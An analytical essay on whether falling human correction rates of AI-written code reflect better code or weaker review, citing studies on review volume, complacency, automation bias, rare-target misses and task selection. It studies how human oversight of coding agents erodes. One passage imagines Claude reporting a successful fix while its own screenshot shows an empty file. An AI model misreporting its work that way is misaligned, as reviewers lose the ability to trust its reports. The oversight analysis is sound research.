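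METR's results also suggest that the tidier-code scenario has happened at least once. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which for METR includes things like style and following the project's standards. Reviewers would have had less to correct in the newer model's patches, mainly because the patches were cleaner.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so if AI-written code were exactly as good and they reviewed it the same way, they would still send back about a third of it. If a team's reviewers return far less than a third of the AI's changes, either the AI satisfies them better than a project's own contributors satisfied these four maintainers, or they are less demanding. The comparison only works for small bug fixes in mature projects (the human patches averaged about 17 lines), and many teams are less strict. Still, a correction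 rate close to zero may reflect lenient reviewers as well as good code.

METR says it hasn't found a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints. Newer models would very likely do much better.

### More code than people can read

METR's maintainers had time to be careful, but engineers at a company whose output has multiplied have much less. Anthropic explains its own review bottleneck by Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the parts that haven't sped up limit the whole. If colleagues needed an hour a day to read one engineer's changes in 2024, reading today's eightfold output at the same speed would take a full working day, and Osmani writes that "nobody reads eight times as much code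 carefully."

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens to review in this situation. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in about ten months, and by then roughly 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

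Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

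The share of reviews with comments fell, but the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comment doubled. People seem to have had a roughly fixed capacity for careful reviewing, which they spread over more and more changes. The share with comments would therefore have fallen even if the quality of the code had stayed the same.

An approval without comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong or just clicked the button. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a fintech startup, therefore asked two engineers privately whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests.

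He and colleagues also found evidence against simple rubber-stamping of AI-written code. AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The rate of reverts also stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, although He and colleagues acknowledge that many defects don't lead to a revert.

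In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield studied code closer to AI research, from the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. They counted human comments per thousand changed lines in pull requests that a human had reviewed. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the rate fell to 36% of its starting level on pull requests with traces of AI use and to 46% on those without.

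Better AI-written code can't directly explain why people comment less on code written by humans. Some of the code counted as human-written is surely AI-written code that left no trace, but the increase in volume probably explains much of the drop. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than before, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level. This only roughly matches the observed figures, and AI-written code may also need fewer comments per line because it is wordier. But the drop could have happened without any improvement in the code.

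Humans review a smaller share of the pull requests from accounts that submit the most code. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share of these accounts' pull requests that a human reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, compared with about 80% for ordinary contributors who showed no sign of using AI. The share was already low before coding agents were common, so AI isn't the whole reason.

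### What open-source counts can't settle

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub had no recorded review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that 90.6% of the agent-written pull requests it examined had no review comments.

A fairer comparison, limited to repositories where both agents and people contributed, gives a different result. Duma and colleagues found that 29% of the agents' pull requests there went without review, compared with 35% of the humans'. Humans were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests and 25% of the humans'. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, while almost none of the comments on people's work were. Anyone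 who uses comment counts to measure scrutiny has to decide whether to include these instructions.

The number of human comments also depends heavily on the agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation* reports that pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent averaged 1.31 human comments and those by OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.05. Many developers probably check Codex's code before they open the pull request, and the study's data would not include those checks. This is a more likely explanation for the gap than Copilot's code having 26 times as many problems.

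Studies disagree on whether human review of agents' code is getting weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked individual reviewers and found that as they gained experience, they approved more and their comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. But Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code.

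These results can all be true, since a project might start reviewing every agent pull request and still review each one less closely. The results also depend heavily on definitions. Agarwal and colleagues note that the person who starts an agent is often the only one who reads its output. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. I would trust the company study most, because it follows the same workforce over time and can separate a reviewer's effort from the number of changes.

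Surveys suggest that reviewing has changed along with the load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now fixed small problems for them. But the shift would by itself reduce line-by-line corrections.

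*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey that measured more directly how well reviewers understand what they approve. The engineering publication LeadDev released the survey, which covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in November 2026. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies believe that human review is overwhelmed. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The effort that goes into manual review evidently varies widely. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

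### How much AI reviewers catch

Companies have responded to the bottleneck by having AI review the code. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Whether this makes up for less thorough human review depends on how many flaws the AI reviewers find.

*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on 584 pull requests with known defects, and the best systems caught about a third of them. A reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can still miss most defects. By the benchmark's standard, people would find 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on 2,269 review tasks that run over several rounds and found that they were more likely to miss defects that were complex or didn't stand out.

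The same caution applies to Anthropic's reviewer. According to Osmani, the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers can therefore act on a finding without much doubt, but the figure doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer misses.

Newer models probably catch more than the ones in these benchmarks, and people miss a great deal too. An AI reviewer that finds a third of the defects in every change could easily find more than a tired colleague who reviews only one change in five. But AI review doesn't seem to free up enough time for people to read changes properly. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This may be partly because overloaded developers are the most likely to try it.

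### Whether people should read every line

Some engineers think this worry about reading is misplaced, and Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. On this view, people were never good at finding deep bugs, and they have even less chance of finding them in hundreds of lines of plausible AI-written code. They approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass, so the review gives false assurance and delays the work. Agents can read the whole codebase, run the tests and repair what they find. Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

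Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, takes a milder position. Every change still needs some review and a person who answers for it, but a careful human reading of every line is no longer always the best way to check. How quickly a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread work and how hard it is to undo a failure that the checks miss. A broken export button is easy to fix, but a subtle error in training code might spoil weeks of experiments before anyone suspects it.

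The older studies support much of this. If only 14% of review comments concern defects, an hour spent writing a better test may well prevent more bugs than an hour spent reading code. Monperrus's case for going further is weaker, because it comes from a position paper with no new experiment and relies on agents catching what people would have caught. *CR-Bench-v2*, by contrast, concludes that agents should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged. Monperrus also concedes that shared blind spots are a problem, and suggests requiring several different models to agree.

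Even if the reply is entirely right, it doesn't support using the correction count as evidence. Like the Claude Code team, which deliberately cut review time, a team that follows Osmani's advice will correct less because it has chosen to read less. The falling count would mainly reflect the team's growing trust in its automated checks, and people would need another way to find out whether that trust is justified.

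## Whether reviewers relax as AI code gets better

Reviewers can relax without deciding to, because the AI has been right so often that they have stopped expecting mistakes. Unlike a team that decides to read less code, they may not notice the change. Corrections fall in both cases. But if people check less because there are fewer mistakes to find, the fall is still a sign of better code.

Engineers reviewing Claude's code may make fewer corrections for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Suppose Claude tries to fix the export button, reports success and attaches a screenshot in which the exported file is empty. An engineer might skip the screenshot because Claude has got hundreds of similar repairs right and a broken button does little harm, which is justified trust. But if Claude gets one such repair in five wrong, or if a failed export would lose a customer's records, skipping the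 screenshot is complacency. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the harm its errors could do warrant. Another engineer might see the empty file and approve the change anyway, assuming that Claude knows what it is doing. This is automation bias, which means following an automated system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

Rubber-stamping is approving a change without examining it closely enough to find its flaws. Reviewers may do this for any reason, such as complacency, overload or a manager's instruction to hurry.

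### When checking less makes sense

Checking takes time, and sometimes it isn't worth it. A reviewer should look at a change only while

*probability of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of looking*

Suppose a review takes half an hour and catches half of all flaws, and a flaw that gets through takes ten hours to fix. If 30% of changes are flawed, the average review saves an hour and a half, three times as long as it takes. If a better model brings the share down to 4%, the average review saves only 12 minutes, and the engineer should spend the half hour on something else. Reviewing breaks even when 10% of changes are flawed. For a flaw that would waste 200 hours, perhaps by spoiling a training run, the break-even point is 0.5%, so reviewing stays worthwhile for much longer as models improve.

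The correction count can mislead even when reviewers act rationally. In the ten-hour example, if 11% of changes are flawed, reviewers fix 5.5 flaws per 100 changes and miss another 5.5. If a slightly better model lowers the share to 9%, the reviewers rightly stop reviewing. Corrections then drop to zero, while missed flaws rise from 5.5 to 9. The team is better off because it saves 50 hours of reviewing, but someone who saw only the correction count would think the AI had stopped making mistakes.

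Real reviewers don't know the error rate and mostly estimate it from the errors they find. If 12% of changes are flawed and they catch half, they see a flaw in 6% of changes, conclude that the rate is below the break-even point, and stop reviewing too early. They then find no flaws, which seems to confirm the decision. They would discover the mistake only through a later failure, such as a crash or a customer's complaint.

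The reviewer also spends the half hour, while somebody else may have to spend the ten hours. So skipping a review can make sense for the reviewer even when it is complacent from the company's point of view.

### Complacency and automation bias in the laboratory

Aviation psychologists have worried about complacency for decades. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine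 were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine kept changing.

When watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task, they did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So complacency in this experiment depended mainly on where busy people put their attention, which suggests that engineers who review one agent's work while directing several others are at risk of it. But coding agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, and companies replace the models every few months, so the agents' reliability looks more like the variable condition, in which people stayed alert.

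In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. If they are right, a company can't assume that its reviewers will avoid these problems because they are experienced or because a policy tells them to be careful.

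A more recent experiment with radiologists shows how strong automation bias can be. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

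| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so these gaps reflect both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. As *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out, the AI was also simulated, so the figures describe how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from an AI and don't apply directly to a working product. Still, the very experienced radiologists could presumably have rated most of these images correctly on their own, and they got more than half of them wrong when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong.

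Expertise may protect people better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The sample is small, but it suggests that not everyone defers to the AI.

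The more optimistic study may not be the better guide to engineers at AI companies, even though most of them are experts. An excellent engineer who approves a change to an unfamiliar system may be closer to the inexperienced readers, because programming skill doesn't include knowledge of that particular code. A reviewer of AI-written code also sees the AI's answer before forming their own view, often with a confident explanation and passing tests.

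### Rare flaws are easier to miss

Even reviewers who keep looking at every change may catch a smaller share of the flaws simply because flaws have become rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this effect in 2005. They asked people to search for a target in cluttered images, somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. The researchers attributed the increase to people giving up each search a little sooner as they kept correctly answering "nothing there", until they stopped before they would have found the target.

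The effect also seems to exist in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in a single session, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work. The two readings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since one was real work and the other an experiment. But the radiologists missed more cancers in real work, where one would expect them to try harder because they thought patients' lives were at stake.

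The more recent literature mostly treats the effect as real and hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among the people affected and calls the effect "particularly stubborn". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 people. If the explanation in its title is correct, a reviewer can have the code on the screen for the usual ten minutes without paying proper attention to it.

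Fleck and Mitroff offer a good counterargument in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search for tools among other objects, and let half of them take back their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
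|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their responses, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. Engineers reviewing code can usually correct themselves too, by withdrawing an approval or opening another pull request. They also take minutes over a change, whereas these participants took less than three seconds per image. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explained misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they cited a laboratory study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues' later result suggests that rarity has a similar effect even when people work more slowly, but it isn't clear that the mechanism is the same.

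### What falling detection does to the count

The number of corrections equals the number of flaws times the share that reviewers notice, so if reviewers notice a smaller share as flaws become rarer, corrections fall faster than flaws. If the share of flawed changes falls from 50% to 1% and reviewers behave like the people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the flaws they find fall from 46.5 per 100 changes to 0.7. That is a 66-fold drop in corrections for a 50-fold drop in flaws.

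The count exaggerates the improvement by about a third, but the flaws that get through still fall from 3.5 per 100 changes to 0.3. The rarity of flaws alone is unlikely to make reviewers miss so many that more get through than before.

If the number of flaws halves, more flaws escape in total only if the share that reviewers miss more than doubles. That can happen if reviewers used to catch most flaws. Suppose 100 changes contain 60 flaws and reviewers catch 80% of them, making 48 corrections and missing 12 flaws. If the number of flaws halves and reviewers now catch only 50%, they make 15 corrections and miss 15 flaws. Corrections have fallen by more than two thirds, but the merged code has become slightly worse. The rarity of flaws wouldn't cause such a large drop in detection at these flaw rates, but complacency or overload might.

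If reviewers caught only 30% of the flaws to begin with, as may well be true of subtle bugs, they already miss 70%, and that share can't double. Halving the number of flaws must therefore reduce the number that escape, however careless the reviewers become. But the correction count can still greatly exaggerate the improvement. If the share they catch falls from 30% to 3%, corrections drop from 18 to about 1 while the number of flaws only halves. A lapse in review that was already poor therefore mostly inflates the apparent gain, rather than hiding worse code as a lapse in careful review can.

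The averages also don't show how often reviewers miss unusual flaws. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that, in a game where players look for illegal items in luggage, detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players seem to have adjusted to each item's frequency separately.

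A reviewer who still often sees clumsy variable names might therefore stay good at spotting them but miss a kind of error that appears once in a thousand changes. In AI research, one such error would be test questions leaking into the training data, which inflates the model's scores without crashing the code.

### Whether programmers behave this way

One fair objection is that reviewing code is nothing like the tasks in most of these experiments, such as watching a gauge or looking for a hammer in a picture. A bug usually has no characteristic appearance, so the reviewer has to work out what the code will do to find it. Engineers also have to deal with the consequences of what they approve, whereas laboratory participants go home after an hour. If an approved change crashes the next day, the crash reminds the reviewer that the AI makes mistakes, and similar reminders seem to have kept people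 alert in the flight simulation. The objection is weakest for errors that cause no obvious failure, because a reviewer who never hears about a missed error has no reason to become more careful.

Experiments on programmers are therefore more relevant, though few measure what matters most here. In one of the best known, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an early AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants were writing code with AI rather than reviewing it. The experiment is also now of historical interest because AI assistants have changed greatly since.

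Newer studies have mostly examined whether people judge code differently when they think an AI wrote it, and many have found distrust. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests by humans and by AI. The respondents don't sound complacent. About 65% said they initially trust the AI's pull requests less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI's pull request and 19% said they would block a human's.

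However, people may not review code the way they say they do. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. The code came from projects that predate ChatGPT, so people had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a made-up AI tool. Reviewers looked at a segment for longer when it had the label. For one 25-line segment, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%.

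Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data didn't support this. Short jumps between fixation points suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, and the jumps were about equally long with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped. One test manager in the study trusted AI with logic more than they trusted people, and said they didn't pay much attention to the labelled code unless they had time to spare.

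Distrust also seems to fade once people use AI themselves. In a study at a large Chinese technology company by Gai and colleagues, reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed four snippets, randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or the author. The seniority label did, so the engineers weren't judging the code alone, though some may have overlooked the AI label because it was in the commit message.

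If reviewers were unusually hard on AI-written code two years ago and now treat it like anyone else's, they will correct it less even if it hasn't improved. That drop in corrections would come from reviewers losing a prejudice rather than becoming complacent.

Butler and colleagues also mention that some participants left no comments even on snippets with planted bugs. The researchers required later participants to leave at least one comment. They don't report how many people had left none, and engineers filling in a research questionnaire have less reason to care than engineers protecting their own product. Still, reviewers can approve buggy code without comment, and experimenters can't assume that participants will review carefully just because they know they are being studied.

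Code complexity may affect reviewers more than being told that an AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Telling developers that an AI had written the revision had no statistically supported effect, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. As people give agents longer and harder tasks, reviewers could catch a smaller share of the flaws even if they are just as careful and no more trusting.

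Other evidence suggests that knowing AI wrote the code can help reviewers. In a laboratory study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also review, participants who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests attracted slightly more human comments than similar ones by the same people. So there is little support for the idea that programmers approve code with less checking because a machine wrote it. But none of these studies followed the same reviewers for months while the AI got better, which is when the older research would lead us to expect complacency.

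### What experienced users of Claude Code do

The closest thing to such a study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%.

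Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which suggests they weren't simply becoming complacent. People with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does after one user message), and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

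That interpretation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the complacency story, in which people switch on automatic approval and stop watching. A beginner who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it when Claude asks for approval, while an experienced user who has turned off those requests can only interrupt. Part of the rise may therefore be objections that users would otherwise have made by refusing.

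Claude also does more per turn for expert users, so there is more to interrupt. Anthropic's later study of expertise found that a typical instruction led to about 5 actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert sessions. If new and experienced users differ by about as much, then new users' rate of 5% of turns is one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' rate of 9% is one per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less per action. This is a rough calculation because the later study rated people's expertise in the task at hand, not how long they had used the tool. But it shows that whether experienced users interrupt more or less depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took the per-turn figures at face value and still described experienced users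 as not intervening "much more often".

It is also unclear how much oversight people give up when they stop approving actions one at a time. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. Perhaps nearly all of the requests were fine. But if people were mostly clicking "yes" without reading, switching to automatic approval removes little oversight, and an engineer who then watches the whole run with some care may be supervising better than before.

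Another of the study's findings suggests that people may not save their attention for the work that most needs it. Among customers who connect to Claude through their own software, humans were involved in some way in 87% of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and that experienced users probably account for more of the complex tasks. The drop may be harmless, since complex tasks aren't always dangerous. But complex work is harder to get right and harder to check, so a rational inspector would want a strong reason to look at it less closely.

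Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. Outside users seem to have become more willing to interrupt as they gained experience. If Anthropic's engineers did too, interventions fell despite that, and a better model is the more likely reason. Claude also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A good, well-timed question prevents a later correction, and a fall in corrections for this reason is a real improvement in how the agent works.

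The data also suggest that trust and model capability can grow at different rates. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It grew without jumping when Anthropic released new models, which Anthropic reads as a sign that capability wasn't the only cause. Anthropic suggests that regular users were gradually building trust and trying more ambitious work, and that the product was improving.

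Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, the typical user has been overcautious rather than complacent. People could then cut back on checking for years with good reason, and their corrections would keep falling even if Anthropic never released another model.

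## Which tasks are given to AI and enter the count

The correction rate is an average over the tasks people give the AI, so it can change a lot when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose people edit the AI's work on 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, the correction rate is 35%. If the team then gives the AI more easy tasks, raising their share to 90%, the rate falls to 15%, even though the AI does no better on either kind of task.

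Now suppose a much better model halves both rates. In response, the engineers start giving it their hardest problems, so 90% of the tasks are now hard. The overall rate rises from 15% to 27.5%, and anyone who follows only that figure will think the AI has got worse.

| | Easy tasks edited | Hard tasks edited | Share of tasks that are easy | Overall edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10% | 60% | 50% | 35% |
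| Same model, more routine work | 10% | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| Better model, harder work | 5% | 30% | 10% | 27.5% |

Something similar may have happened to another of Anthropic's measures. The longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping had been growing for months, but they got somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic suspects this was because the users and their work had changed. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people were returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

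### What people hand over

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). They tended to give Claude work that was boring, self-contained or easy to check, and code whose quality didn't matter much. They kept design decisions and anything that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. They also did some very easy tasks themselves, because explaining a ten-minute task to Claude could take longer than doing it.

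A low correction rate on the tasks people delegate is therefore weak evidence about the tasks they keep. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is estimated to fail half the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours in METR's fixed set, about 3.5 hours in Anthropic's usage data for customers who connect through their own software, and about 19 hours in its data for the Claude.ai website. Anthropic partly attributes the longer times in its usage data to users bringing tasks they are confident will work. But users can also split up a long task and correct the model along the way, so selection accounts for only some of the gap.

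If people had always delegated the same easy tasks, the correction rate would be too low every year, but selection would make it fall only if the delegated tasks got easier. Most of the public evidence suggests that they got harder. In the 2025 study, Anthropic compared 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code transcripts from February and August. On a scale from 1 to 5, average complexity rose from 3.2 (a typical task was finding out why a Python module wouldn't import) to 3.8 (building a caching system). Building new features rose from 14.3% of use to 36.9%, and design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Over the same six months, human messages per session fell from an average of 6.2 to 4.1. If the work really got harder, the help Claude needed with any given task fell by more than that.

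These are shares of use, so they don't show whether the staff did more design work in total or just stopped using Claude for other things. A new feature also isn't necessarily harder than an obscure bug. Among Anthropic's outside users, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis doubled to about 20%. If fixing bugs takes more back-and-forth than drafting a document, that change alone would lower the correction rate. But the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%, and by about a third or more within building, fixing and operating software, which suggests people were also handing over more ambitious work of each kind.

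### Failed attempts that leave no correction

Some of the AI's worst work never enters the count. Suppose engineers give an agent 100 tasks. It does 60 well, the engineers edit its work on 20, and they give up on the other 20 and write that code themselves. The edit rate leaves out the 20 they gave up on, so it is 20 out of 80, or 25%. A year later the agent is no better, but the engineers have learned to spot a hopeless attempt early. They now give up on 35 tasks and edit 5. The edit rate has dropped to 5 out of 65, less than 8%, even though people are writing more code by hand.

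A better agent can raise the edit rate in the same way. If it turned 10 of the original 20 hopeless attempts into code worth editing, the rate would be 30 out of 90, or a third.

The correction rate should catch more of these failures because it includes cases where a person takes over, but only if the log records the takeover. METR (2026) used a model to judge 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also evaluated each transcript separately, so it couldn't detect when someone had started a new session to retry a failed one. If an engineer closes a session that is going wrong and starts again, the log may show two sessions with no corrections, and a judge like this one could score both as successes.

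Anthropic's judge may be stricter, since it is supposed to pass only sessions where Claude clearly succeeded. Giving up also seems fairly rare among experienced users. Among outside users' sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found that 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures leave out sessions whose code someone later threw away, but silent failures would have to become much more common to explain a large fall in corrections among professional engineers.

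### Work that exists only because AI made it cheap

People also use AI for things they would not have done by hand. Staff in the 2025 study estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened otherwise, including interactive dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory experiments. Separately, Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as "papercut" fixes, small repairs that people say they would normally put off.

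The 27% is rough because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points, starting at 0–20%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, a person who did no new work counted as 10%. METR's judge study has a more concrete figure from a smaller sample. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and decided that they wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI. Those made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

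METR uses "Cadillac task" to mean a task done with AI that is worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from colleagues, such as building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. A separate METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers is consistent with this. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. METR had suspected that people were moving to less valuable tasks that are quick to do with AI, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

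Some of the new work is important. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, and Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise.

To estimate how much such work could lower the correction rate, suppose people correct Claude on 40% of the tasks they would have done anyway and on none of the new ones. If 27% of all tasks are new, the overall rate is 29%, about a quarter lower. That is the largest reduction a 27% share could produce, since some dashboards surely need correcting too. But the 27% estimate dates from August 2025, and the share has probably grown now that engineers merge so much more code.

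The effect also depends on whether the company counts sessions or changes. Suppose a team has 1,000 sessions a month, of which 300 need a correction. If it adds 800 small fixes, each in its own session, and corrects 5% of them, the correction rate falls from 30% to about 19%. If one long session produces all 800 fixes, the correction rate barely changes, but the edit rate would still fall because it is measured per change.

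### How task selection spoiled METR's experiment

METR ran into the same problem in reverse. Its early-2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down, and in August it began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. By February 2026, METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, but it announced that it was changing the design because the results had become unreliable (METR, 2026).

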